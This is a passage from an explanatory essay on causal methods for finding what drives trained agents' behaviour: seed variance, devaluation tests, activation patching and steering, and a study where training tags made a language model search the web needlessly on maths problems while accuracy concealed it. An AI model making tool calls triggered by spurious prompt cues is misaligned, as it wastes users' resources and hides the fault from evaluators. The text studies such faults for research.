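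Even the four cells may be averages over a variable that nobody recorded, such as wall colour. The uniform agent might always follow the pill when the walls are blue and choose at random when they are red. If half the mazes have blue walls, the table would look the same.

### One trained agent or many

More rollouts of agent A give a more precise estimate of what agent A does, but almost no information about what another agent would do after the same training. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to a single rat in a maze, and the algorithm that produced it to the rat's subspecies. Two agents from one algorithm can differ because the random seed sets their networks' starting weights and affects what they encounter in training.

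Suppose an analyst wants to estimate what share of agents trained in the two matched mazes would follow the floor. Agent A does, but it counts as only one observation, however many times the analyst runs it. With a flat prior on the share, the 95% interval is therefore 16% to 99%. If ten independently trained agents all followed the floor, the interval would be 72% to 99.8%.

More generally, suppose an analyst trains m agents, runs each one n times and averages their effects. The variance of the result is roughly

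```
(variance between agents) / m  +  (variance between rollouts) / (m × n)
```

Increasing n reduces only the second term. If half of all agents have an effect of 1 and the rest an effect of 0, the first term gives a standard error of 0.5 for one agent and 0.11 for twenty.

Differences between seeds are often hidden until researchers separate the cues. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added layer and the order of the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. In the training data, shared words were a useful sign that one sentence followed from the other. The researchers then tested pairs with the same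 words but different meanings, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same pattern in image recognition, medicine and other fields.

Results also vary between seeds in larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the differences between seeds in fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model were larger than the effect of any change the researchers tried to the data or training recipe. They estimated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per training version. Their three runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but with so few runs the 95% interval for the true standard deviation was 2.3 to 27.7. The model did reason in Greek with every seed,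 so some behaviour was stable. An analyst therefore has to measure the variation separately for each behaviour of interest.

Small groups of seeds can also produce false differences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs with identical settings, split into two groups of five. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016 for the difference between the groups, although only the seeds differed. Training takes a lot of compute, however, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that most researchers used three to ten runs.

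Detecting rare failures requires training more agents. Patterson and colleagues studied DQN on a simple navigation task, where about 5% of the trained agents performed very badly. At that rate, a sample of ten agents has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of including none of these failures. It takes 59 agents to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Patterson and colleagues also distinguish confidence intervals from tolerance intervals. A confidence interval for the mean narrows as the number of agents grows. A tolerance interval gives a range that contains a chosen share of agents, such as 90%, with a stated level of confidence, and it stays wide if the agents differ. If half of all agents follow the pill and half follow the floor, a study of 1,000 agents would estimate the mean effect as 0.5 ± 0.03, although no agent has an effect near 0.5. A plot with one point per agent would show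 the two groups.

Whether to run more test episodes per agent or train more agents depends on the claim. Someone deciding whether to use a particular agent needs many rollouts of it, while someone deciding whether to train agents in matched mazes needs results from many agents. Brown and Young's 27,600 test episodes per agent describe each agent well, but they are weak evidence about what any single training history usually produces, because there was only one agent for each history.

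### Updating the odds between two explanations

A single episode can be strong evidence when the analyst is considering only a few definite explanations. Suppose an agent follows either the pill or the floor, and 99% of the time it goes where that cue points. The analyst puts it in a maze, and it goes left.

| Maze | Chance of going left if it follows the pill | Chance of going left if it follows the floor | Ratio, floor to pill |
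|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, pill left | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Grass, pill right | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 |

By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. The odds do not change in the matched maze, but in the switched maze even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of the floor. An analyst who first thought the pill nine times more likely than the floor would end at 11 to 1 in favour of the floor.

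These odds compare only the two explanations in the table. An agent confused by the switched maze and picking an end at random would go left half the time, so a single left turn favours the floor explanation over random choice by only about 2 to 1. Ten left turns in ten such mazes would raise those odds to more than 900 to 1. Those turns would not rule out the possibility that the agent goes left whenever either cue points left, which the analyst can check by testing the agent in a sand maze with the pill on the left.

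An analyst can calculate in advance which test is likely to be most useful. *Probability trees and the value of a single intervention* (2022) defines the expected information gain of an intervention and shows how to estimate it before intervening. If the pill and the floor are equally likely to be driving the behaviour, a perfect test would provide one bit of information. The switched maze provides 0.92 bits on average, and the matched maze none.

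The method comes from Déletang and colleagues' mimic experiment. A red agent and a blue agent stand in a corridor, and both step left or right at the same moment. One agent, the leader, moves at random. The other copies the leader's move in the same step, except that 10% of the time it moves at random. The analyst has to find out which agent leads.

Watching them does not help. The researchers estimated from 1,000 rollouts how often each pair of steps occurred, then wrote the same probabilities in two ways:

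```
blue leads:  P(blue, red) = P(blue) × P(red | blue)
red leads:   P(blue, red) = P(red) × P(blue | red)
```

Both products give the same number for every pair of steps, so the probability that blue leads stays at 0.5 whatever the agents do. The researchers then forced the red agent to step left. Because they chose that step themselves, it is not evidence about who leads, and its factor drops out of the calculation. Only blue's response counts. If blue leads, it still steps left half the time. If red leads, blue steps left with some higher probability m. When blue does step left,

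```
P(blue leads) = 0.5 / (0.5 + m)
```

and when it steps right, the m in the formula becomes 1 − m. The published results are 0.361 after a left step and 0.823 after a right step. A matching step is therefore weak evidence that red leads, while a mismatch is stronger evidence that blue does.

Those results imply that m is about 0.89, meaning that the imitator fails to match on about one step in ten. The description of the imitator instead suggests 0.95, because a random choice between left and right would match half the time.

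Pedro Ortega, one of the paper's authors, had developed the approach earlier. His *Bayesian Causal Induction* (2011) argued that learning causes from experience generally requires both interventions and constraints on the possible explanations. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) applies similar reasoning to a barometer. Seeing a low reading does not show whether the weather controls the barometer or the reverse, but if someone sets the barometer to low by hand, looking at the weather afterward provides evidence. The constraints matter as much as the intervention because an explanation the analyst never listed cannot gain probability.

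### An agent that cannot be rerun

Sometimes the analyst has only a record of one episode and no access to the agent. Déletang and colleagues' gated-room experiment imitates this situation. One of two gates opens at random and lets the agent into one of two identical rooms, each containing a red pill and a green pill. An unknown agent enters through the left gate and takes the red pill. The analyst must infer whether it would also have taken the red pill if the right gate had opened instead.

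An analyst who had the agent and a simulator could rewind the episode and open the other gate. The researchers didn't have these, so they trained two other agents, one with rewards for red pills and one with rewards for green pills, and measured how each behaved. They assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be either type.

The published answer is that the agent would have taken the red pill with probability 0.992. The calculation behind it appears to be short. If each reference agent takes its own colour with probability 0.996, then seeing the unknown agent take red makes it the red type with probability 0.996. The prediction for the other room averages over the two types:

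```
0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992
```

Nobody observed the unknown agent in the right-hand room, so our confidence in this answer rests almost entirely on the assumption that only two types exist. A third type might take red in the left room and green in the right, and the observed episode would fit it as well as the first type. If all three types were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent would have taken red in the right-hand room would fall to 0.499. If only 2% of agents belonged to the third type, the probability would be about 0.95.

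Déletang and colleagues accept this limit, writing that an analyst without a suitable reference class cannot hope to make meaningful counterfactual claims, and that such claims are not empirically verifiable. Building a reference class again requires multiple training seeds, since one agent of each type cannot show how much agents of that type vary. An analyst who knows how the unknown agent was trained could train many agents in the same way and use the observed mixture of behaviours as the prior. A longer record of the agent itself would be better. If the gates opened at random and the record includes episodes in the right-hand room, the analyst can count how often the agent took the red pill there.

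## Testing for memory, habit and other internal cues

An agent may follow internal cues, such as a memory, a habit or a belief about what is rewarded, as well as external cues that an analyst can see and change, such as a lamp or a floor tile. Either kind can stand in for the reward object. For example, an agent that always fetches a key before going to the door will keep collecting the reward for as long as that habit suits the environment. To test for internal cues, the analyst can change the environment so that the memory or habit no longer fits it, or change the numbers inside the network directly.

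### Memory, and a wall that replaces it

Déletang and colleagues tested for memory in a T-maze with a wide corridor. A tile at the start is grass if the reward is at the left end and sand if it is at the right. The agent sees only the squares next to it, so when it has to turn, it can see neither the tile nor the reward. One agent had an LSTM layer, which carries information from one step to the next. The other had none, so its actions could depend only on what it saw at that moment.

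When undisturbed, both agents nearly always reached the reward. The agent without memory relied on its position. While it could still see the tile, it moved towards the left wall for grass and the right wall for sand, and it later chose which way to turn based on which wall was nearer. The agent with memory also took the direct path along the correct side, so the route does not show whether an agent is relying on its position. Midway through the run, both agents were on the correct side at least 98% of the time.

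The researchers therefore let each agent take three steps and then pushed it to the opposite wall. They ran 1,000 rollouts with the push and 1,000 without.

| Cue | Push | Agent with memory succeeds | Agent without memory succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | none | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Sand | none | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Grass | to the right wall | 99.6% | 10.7% |
| Sand | to the left wall | 99.6% | 0.4% |

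An agent without memory cannot distinguish being pushed to the right wall from having walked there after seeing sand, so it turns right. The 0.4% may mean that it never succeeded, since with a flat prior, 0 successes in 250 rollouts give an estimate of 0.4%. The 10.7% is too high to come from zero successes, and the paper does not explain it. The agent cannot have remembered the grass, so it must have drifted back across the corridor by chance or gone back far enough to see the tile again.

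In the causal graph, the cue F affects the chosen end T by two routes, one through the agent's position P and one through its memory:

```
F → P → T     position
F → T         memory
```

The push sets P by intervention, so any remaining effect of the cue must come through memory. To measure this effect, the analyst holds the agent at the right wall and compares the two cues. Sand runs without a push can serve for half of the comparison, because the agent is nearly always at the right wall in them anyway:

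```
P(T = left | do(P = right), F = grass) − P(T = left | F = sand)

with memory:      0.996 − 0.004 = 0.992
without memory:   0.107 − 0.023 = 0.084
```

An agent that recovers from the push remembers something from before it, but not necessarily the tile. It may remember which wall it was following. Pushing it from side to side at random all the way up the corridor would make its past positions useless as a record of the tile, without disrupting any memory of the tile itself.

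The analyst can also intervene on the agent's memory. The simulator records this memory at each step, so the analyst could copy it from a grass run into a sand run at the same square and see whether the agent now turns left. This test would also help with an agent that has a memory layer but may not use it, since such an agent can learn to follow the wall too.

### A habit of fetching the key

In another of Déletang and colleagues' experiments, the agent starts in a room with a key and a door, and the reward lies behind the door. Agent A trained with the door open in some runs and closed in others. Agent B trained only with the door closed, so it had to fetch the key in every successful run. When the researchers tested both agents with open and closed doors, agent A collected the reward in 97.7% of runs and agent B in 99.1%.

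The researchers wanted to know whether the state of the door, D, affects the reward, R, through the key, K. An open door also affects the reward directly, because the agent can walk through it. A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect that travels along one chain of arrows, here D → K → R. The analyst calculates it by measuring the two links separately and combining them.

Observation alone gives the wrong answer for the link from key to reward. Agent A collected the reward in 97.4% of the runs in which it took the key and 98.9% of those in which it did not, as if the key were useless. The door confounds this comparison, because agent A rarely leaves the key behind unless the door is open. Interventions on the key and the door give different figures:

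| Intervention | Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has the key | collects the reward | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Agent does not have the key | collects the reward | 0.497 | 0.334 |
| Door closed | takes the key | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Door open | takes the key | 0.513 | 0.996 |

The paper combines the links in a function f, which gives the chance of reward when the agent treats the key as it would with the door in state d:

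```
f(D = d) = Σ_k P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) P(K = k | do(D = d))
```

There are only two values of k, so the difference between a closed door (c) and an open one (o) is a product of two effects:

```
f(D = c) − f(D = o) = [effect of key on reward] × [effect of door on taking key]

Agent A:   (0.979 − 0.497) × (0.998 − 0.513) = 0.482 × 0.485 = 0.234
Agent B:   (0.993 − 0.334) × (0.998 − 0.996) = 0.659 × 0.002 = 0.001
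```

Agent B's path effect is close to zero because the door hardly influences whether it takes the key, even though the key matters a great deal to its success. An analyst who reported only the product could not tell which of the two links was weak. The separate links also show that agent A takes the key in about half of the runs with an open door, contrary to the paper's description that it picks up the key only if the door is closed.

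The figure of 0.234 averages over closed and open doors and is not accurate for either case. No agent can get through a closed door without the key, so agent A's 0.497 must come almost entirely from runs with an open door. The key therefore raises its success by about 0.96 when the door is closed and by about 0 when it is open. Multiplying these increases by 0.485 gives path effects of about 0.47 and 0.

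By the same reasoning, if open and closed doors are equally common, agent B's 0.334 without the key means that it reached the reward behind an open door only about two thirds of the time, whereas agent A almost always did. The paper does not discuss agent B's failures at open doors. Habit may have kept it from using them, or it may simply have been confused because it had always been able to fetch a key in training.

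These tests show that agent B takes the key whether or not it needs it, but not whether it would still do so if the reward behind the door became worthless.

### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists face a similar problem when they study rats. A rat may press a lever because it expects food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. To find out which, experimenters use a test called outcome devaluation, in which they make the food unattractive after training and check whether the rat still presses.

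Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then created an aversion to the first food in one group and to the second food in a control group. In the final test, the lever produced no food. The rats with an aversion to the first food pressed less than the control group.

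If pressing the lever had still produced food, the rats could have learned from the bad taste to stop. Because pressing produced none, they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. The control rats had also acquired an aversion, so a general effect of the procedure cannot explain the difference between the groups.

Experimenters can also devalue a food temporarily by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse served as its own control, taking the test once after filling up on the flavour it had earned in training and once after filling up on another.

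If an animal keeps pressing for a devalued food, psychologists usually call the behaviour habitual. In the classic result, animals and people respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes this result as repeatedly replicated. However, *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats still pressed less for devalued alcohol after at least 100 training sessions. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining them.

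Whether an agent forms a habit depends on the training procedure as well as the length of training. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, every trial began with a lever sliding into the rats' cage. The rats responded to devaluation after one session but quickly became insensitive to it with further training. An analyst therefore cannot infer habit from long training alone.

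An action can also persist because the animal has not fully registered the devaluation. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) taught thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar water, then made them ill. The next day, with no sugar water available, these rats performed the second action less than the controls did, but the first action just as much. In a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again before the test also cut back on the first action. From the first experiment alone, an analyst could have mistaken the first action for a habit.

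### Why a frozen policy may not respond

An artificial agent may be unable to detect that a reward has changed. Suppose an analyst edits the maze program so that the pill gives a reward of 0 instead of 1. If a frozen policy neither observes nor remembers the reward signal, the agent will keep collecting pills exactly as before, whatever drives its behaviour, so its persistence is not evidence of habit.

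The test is informative only if the agent receives information about the change in reward. A visible cue could provide it, such as a coloured label that indicated a pill's worth during training. The agent could also receive its past rewards as an input, like the recurrent network that switched arms after someone swapped the rewards. That network had to choose the wrong arm and receive a low reward before it switched, whereas Adams and Dickinson's rats received no such feedback. A closer equivalent to the rat experiment would show the network the new rewards without letting it choose, then hide them while it chose. The network would need earlier training with such displays, or it might not be able to use them.

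Alternatively, the analyst can let the agent learn about the devalued reward and freeze it again before the test. Simulated learners can go through the same stages as the rats. In the version described in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, pressing a lever and then entering the food tray earns a reward of 1, until poison makes the food worth −1. Suppose that a Q-learning agent discounts later reward by 0.9 and meets the poisoned food only at the tray:

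```
                              Before      After
Q(at tray, enter)              1.0        −1.0
Q(at lever, press)             0.9         0.9     not updated
Planner's value of pressing    0.9        −0.9     0.9 × (−1.0)
```

The Q-learning agent still presses because it updates the value of pressing only after a press, and it has not pressed since the food changed. An agent that plans stops because it works out that pressing leads to food that is now bad. Researchers have often modelled goal-directed behaviour as planning and habit as learning without a model, an approach that *Predictive representations* (2024) reviews. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have more recently questioned these pairings and linked habits to repetition instead.

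### Devaluation tests on artificial agents

The closest test for artificial agents is the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) setup. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced it, and Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified it in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. The environment has two goals. Initially, the first gives a reward of 4 and the second a reward of 2, and the agent learns to head for the first from most places. The first goal lies in a zone that the agent cannot leave once it enters.

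The experimenters then cut the first goal's reward to 1 and start every training episode inside its zone. The agent experiences the lower reward but never retries the routes into the zone. From time to time, the experimenters freeze learning and start the agent anywhere in the environment. If it can combine the new reward with its knowledge of the routes, it should head for the second goal from everywhere outside the zone.

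Wan and colleagues compared four simple learners in a gridworld. Three learned a model of the environment, but only one of these adapted. It kept recalculating the value of randomly chosen squares, so the effect of the lower reward spread to places it had not revisited. The learner without a model kept heading for the first goal, as expected from the Q-learning example. It still earned more than the two model-based learners that failed to adapt, which mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, so ranking the agents by score alone would have been misleading.

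The team also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two deep-learning agents that plan or train with a learned model of the world. Both had to move the tip of a jointed arm to one of two targets, and neither adapted. The researchers inspected DreamerV2's reward predictions. When the agent kept its old training data, its model still overestimated the reward at the first target. When the researchers cleared the old data, the model predicted that reward correctly but lost its accuracy elsewhere. An agent that chooses actions by their expected outcomes can therefore still fail a devaluation test if its reward predictions are wrong.

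Later versions of the test are harder. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the rewards vary at random around averages of 4 and 2, so a single low reward does not reveal a change. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) stresses that the agent gets no explicit signal when the task changes, so it has to recognise the change from the rewards.

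Schulz and Scheuber propose, but have not run, a devaluation test for a language-model agent. One copy would train briefly and another at length. The experimenter would then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and would test both copies without feedback. If an agent kept responding, there would be two explanations to compare:

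| | Weak knowledge of outcomes | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps responding after | brief and long training | long training only |
| Can match responses to outcomes | poorly | well |
| Silencing the link from cue to response | does not help | restores sensitivity |

The test in the last row requires intervening inside the network, and it works only if the experimenter can find separate components for habits and goals. The other rows need only behavioural tests, but observing that a language model persists is not enough. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the number of measurements a model chooses to take as one sign of goal-directedness. It acknowledges that a model can get stuck repeating the same output, so the count does not separate habit from deliberation.

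### Changing what a network represents

A network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, from each observation. In activation patching, the analyst runs the network on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from a run on another input. If the action changes, the replaced activations influence it. In steering, a related technique, the analyst adds or sets activation values to push behaviour in a particular direction.

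In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues used both techniques on a cheese-seeking network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In new mazes where the route to the cheese diverged from the route to the top-right corner, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was short, even after the team controlled for route length.

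About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. The team compared the channels for different cheese positions and found eleven in which the high values moved with the cheese. This was only a correlation, so the network might not have used these channels to choose its route.

To find out, they patched the eleven channels with values from another maze and checked the network's most probable action where the two routes parted. The action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the action mainly through what they encode about the cheese's position. Moving the real cheese would not change the best turn in every maze either, so the 40% would be easier to interpret alongside the effect of moving it.

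The team then chose a place in the maze and set the single matching activation in channel 55 to 5.5. The network often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although the edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner.

To measure this, they calculated the probability of each move along the direct path to a square and took the geometric mean. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. A network that made each correct move with probability 0.65 would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1% of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the team had not found.

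They also calculated a "cheese vector" by recording the activations at the starting square with and without cheese and taking the difference:

```
cheese vector    = activations with cheese − activations without cheese
new activations  = current activations − cheese vector
```

In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding it had no effect, so the vector can't be used to both raise and lower how strongly the network pursues cheese. In many cases, subtracting it had the same effect as stopping the network from detecting cheese at that location.

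These experiments show that the network represents the location of the reward object, the cheese, and uses this to choose actions. As with moving the pill in the maze, the results do not show whether the network goes to the cheese because cheese gives reward.

Researchers have since found more elaborate internal cues. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the agent's activations for each square whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the agent had computed a plan.

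Bush and colleagues altered the plan inside the agent's network, because decoding a plan with a probe does not show that the agent uses it. These changes could steer the agent to carry out a different plan. The agent had learned by a model-free algorithm, so model-free training does not show that an agent acts only from habit.

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes using steering as a substitute for reward. In the proposed test, a language model moves through a maze that contains gold and mould. The experimenter adds a positive steer to its activations when it chooses gold and a negative one when it chooses mould, and gives no written feedback. The steering then stops and the model moves freely. Next, the experimenter swaps the two steers and repeats the process. If the model learns from the steering, it should now seek mould. The steering would let a model with frozen weights detect a change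 in reward, but the paper reports no results.

### Activations the network never produces by itself

Editing a network's activations may push it into a state that it never reaches in an ordinary run, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally chooses. This objection is harder to answer than the similar one about unfamiliar test mazes, because an analyst can look at a rearranged maze and judge how strange it is, but nobody can do that with 32,768 activations.

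Some edits are more vulnerable than others. Mini and colleagues chose the value of 5.5 by trying different sizes on one maze, so nothing guarantees that the network would produce it in that situation. By contrast, subtracting the cheese vector at the starting square of the same maze gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese:

```
with cheese − (with cheese − without cheese) = without cheese
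```

The match is only approximate at other squares, because the team calculated the vector at the start. Adding the vector produces a doubled cheese signal that may never occur in a real maze, which could be why the addition had no effect.

Patching falls between these cases. Every patched-in value comes from a real run, but the combination may be new. Eleven channels from one maze might indicate walls that conflict with those indicated by the other 117. Patching from a different maze with the cheese in the same place controls for this. That control changed 11% of actions, which gives a rough measure of how much mixing two mazes matters. The measure is rough because patching in a different cheese position also creates a conflict with any other channels that track the cheese.

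Schulz and Scheuber list general damage as a possible explanation for the effect of any internal edit, and recommend checking that unrelated abilities remain intact. The behaviour of Mini and colleagues' edited maze network is some evidence against this explanation. A damaged network would probably wander or get stuck, but theirs often took a sensible route to the place they had chosen, and its destination changed when they chose another place.

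Setting an activation to an extreme value can show only that the activation is able to steer the network. To test whether it does so in ordinary runs, the analyst can record the activation's range over many unedited mazes and keep the edits within it. An effect that appears only outside that range is weak evidence about the network's usual behaviour.

An edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret. If an analyst removed the cheese signal from all eleven channels and the network still found the cheese, it might be tracking the cheese in other ways. The analyst would have to remove the signals separately and together, as with the cheese and the dish.

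## Testing whether a prompt cue triggers a language model's tool use

Many language-model agents can call tools, such as web search or a Python interpreter, by writing a request in a set format. A model should call a tool because the question requires it, but if some phrase accompanied such questions in training, the phrase itself may trigger the call. An analyst can test for this by adding or deleting the phrase, which is much simpler than editing a network's activations.

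Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Spurious Tool Use* on models they had trained themselves, so they knew which phrase accompanied which questions.

### Tags on one kind of question

The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually benefit from Python. In each training run, the researchers added one tag to every question in one group and none to the other.

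Three of the tags suggested searching and went on the factual questions. One named `WEB_INDEX_742` as the question's source, another was the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, and the third was an instruction to put the final answer between two markers, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. The other three suggested programming and went on the maths problems: a Python notebook cell header, the opening line of a Python script, and the word "CODE" in brackets. None of the tags affects whether a question needs a tool.

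The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. It trained for 30 steps of 64 questions, so it met each question about twice. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same question. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and each response earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then calculates

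```
advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

and makes the text of responses with a positive advantage more likely. If four of the eight responses are correct, those four have an advantage of about 1 and the others about −1. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

All the text a model writes in one response gets the same advantage. A successful search on a tagged question may therefore reinforce the model's tendency to search in response to the tag, as well as its tendency to search for facts.

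### The same question with and without the tag

After training, the researchers gave each model test questions in two versions, one with the tag and one without. They measured the tag's effect as

```
ΔTool = P(call | question with tag) − P(call | question without tag)
```

The experimenters set the tag themselves, so ΔTool is a causal effect, and the pairing controls for each question's topic and difficulty. To count only needless calls, they tested search tags on maths problems, where a search offers no advantage. The problems came from DeepMath, which was also the source of the training problems, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the model had not trained on.

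| Tag in training | Test problems | Searches with tag | Searches without | Difference (points) | Difference after training without tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 39.2 | 1.4 |
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 19.9 | −0.3 |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 21.7 | 1.5 |
| Reference | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 20.1 | 1.4 |
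| Reference | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 7.7 | 1.0 |

The last column shows results for a model trained on the same questions without tags. The tags hardly affected its behaviour, so the large differences must come from training with tags.

The researchers tested the code tags on factual questions. In the model trained with tags, the opening line of a Python script raised the rate of needless Python calls by 5.2 points. It also raised the rate by 4.1 points in the model trained without tags and by 3.4 points before any training. The model already associated that line with Python, and training with the tag added little. The other two code tags changed the rate by less than one point on the same questions.

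Only a comparison between the two versions of a question can separate a tag's effect from a general tendency to call tools, because a model can make needless calls without a tag. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct called a tool about once per question even on easy GSM8K problems, with no special tag in the prompt. They also found that rewarding only the final answer made tool use more frequent as training continued.

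The content of the question must also have had some influence on whether the models searched. A model that searched whenever it saw the tag would have searched on nearly every tagged maths problem, but the highest rate was 40.1%. Testing factual questions without their usual tag would show how much the models relied on the tag for those questions.

### Correct answers can hide needless searches

With the web-index tag, the share of searches on GSM8K rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, while accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. A model can search the web, ignore the results and still solve the problem. An evaluation that scored only final answers would not have detected the fault, and the training reward did not detect it either.

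Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, use an identity that makes the reason clear. Let c be the share of questions on which a model calls a tool, a₁ its accuracy on those questions and a₀ its accuracy on the rest:

```
accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)
```

If the model is equally accurate with and without a call, the last term is zero and accuracy does not depend on c.

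Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked models questions about molecules in five wordings and offered them tools that returned the answers. A model that called the tool was almost always right, so a₁ was much higher than a₀, and wordings that discouraged calls lowered accuracy. Accuracy can therefore reveal a cue that stops a model from making useful calls, but it may not reveal one that triggers useless calls. The researchers recommend reporting both a model's accuracy and how often it calls tools.

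Accuracy did fall sharply in one of Yang and colleagues' tests, on GSM8K, where the model trained with the answer-format tag scored 93.4% without the tag and 81.6% with it. An analyst would have known from those scores that something was wrong, but not that the model was searching the web.

### A confound in the experiment itself

Search tags caused needless searches, but code tags caused few needless Python calls. Yang and colleagues noticed two possible reasons. One is that the model never learned the maths task. During training, its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. The other is that code tags are worse at triggering a tool. The first experiments could not separate these reasons, because search tags always appeared with the task the model learned and code tags with the one it didn't.

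The researchers added the two missing combinations by putting code tags on factual questions and search tags on maths problems. They then tested each model on the other kind of question, as before. The table gives the range of changes in needless calls, in percentage points.

| Questions tagged in training | Search tags | Code tags |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (accuracy improved) | 7.7 to 39.2 more searches | 0.0 to 3.5 more searches |
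| Maths (accuracy did not improve) | −1.2 to 2.2 more Python calls | −0.3 to 5.2 more Python calls |

The first row shows that learning the task was not enough to make a tag a strong trigger for searching. The model learned to answer factual questions in both cases, but only search tags had that effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that a tag works better when its meaning matches the tool. They treat the notebook tag's 3.5-point change as ordinary variation, although it could be a small real effect. If each rate came from 500 questions, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.3 points, and the model trained without tags changed by 2.2 points in the opposite direction.

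*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also supports the importance of meaning. It gave language models several tools that could do the same job, and the best predictor of which one a model chose was how closely the tool's description matched the user's request.

However, a match in meaning may only help a model learn the association faster. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a training set in which "okay" often opened passages of step-by-step reasoning. After training on ten billion tokens (words or parts of words), a model that had to start its response with "Chicken" solved 37.2% of problems on a maths test, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. An arbitrary word can therefore become an effective cue, though this took far more text than Yang and colleagues used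 in their 30 steps and did not involve reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear whether the code tags failed on factual questions because they had no link to searching or because the model already linked them to Python. Testing a random string of letters as a tag would help distinguish these explanations.

The second row of the table is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model must learn to use a tool well before a tag can become associated with it. Neither kind of tag worked on the maths problems, which fits this idea, but the two rows also differ in the tool, the subject and the test questions. A related explanation is based on how GRPO works. It strengthens a tool call only if responses containing the call tend to earn more than the rest of their group. Searching probably met this condition for factual questions, while Python may not have helped enough on the maths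 problems. To isolate the role of learning, an experimenter could keep the code tags but use easier maths problems on which the model improves, then test copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

### How strong the correlation has to be

In the main experiments, the tag appeared on only one kind of question. To test whether a weaker link would have the same effect, Yang and colleagues trained more models with the answer-format tag and put some of the tags on maths problems. At the 80% level, for example, four in five tagged questions were paired with searching and the rest were maths problems.

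| Tagged questions that went with searching | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
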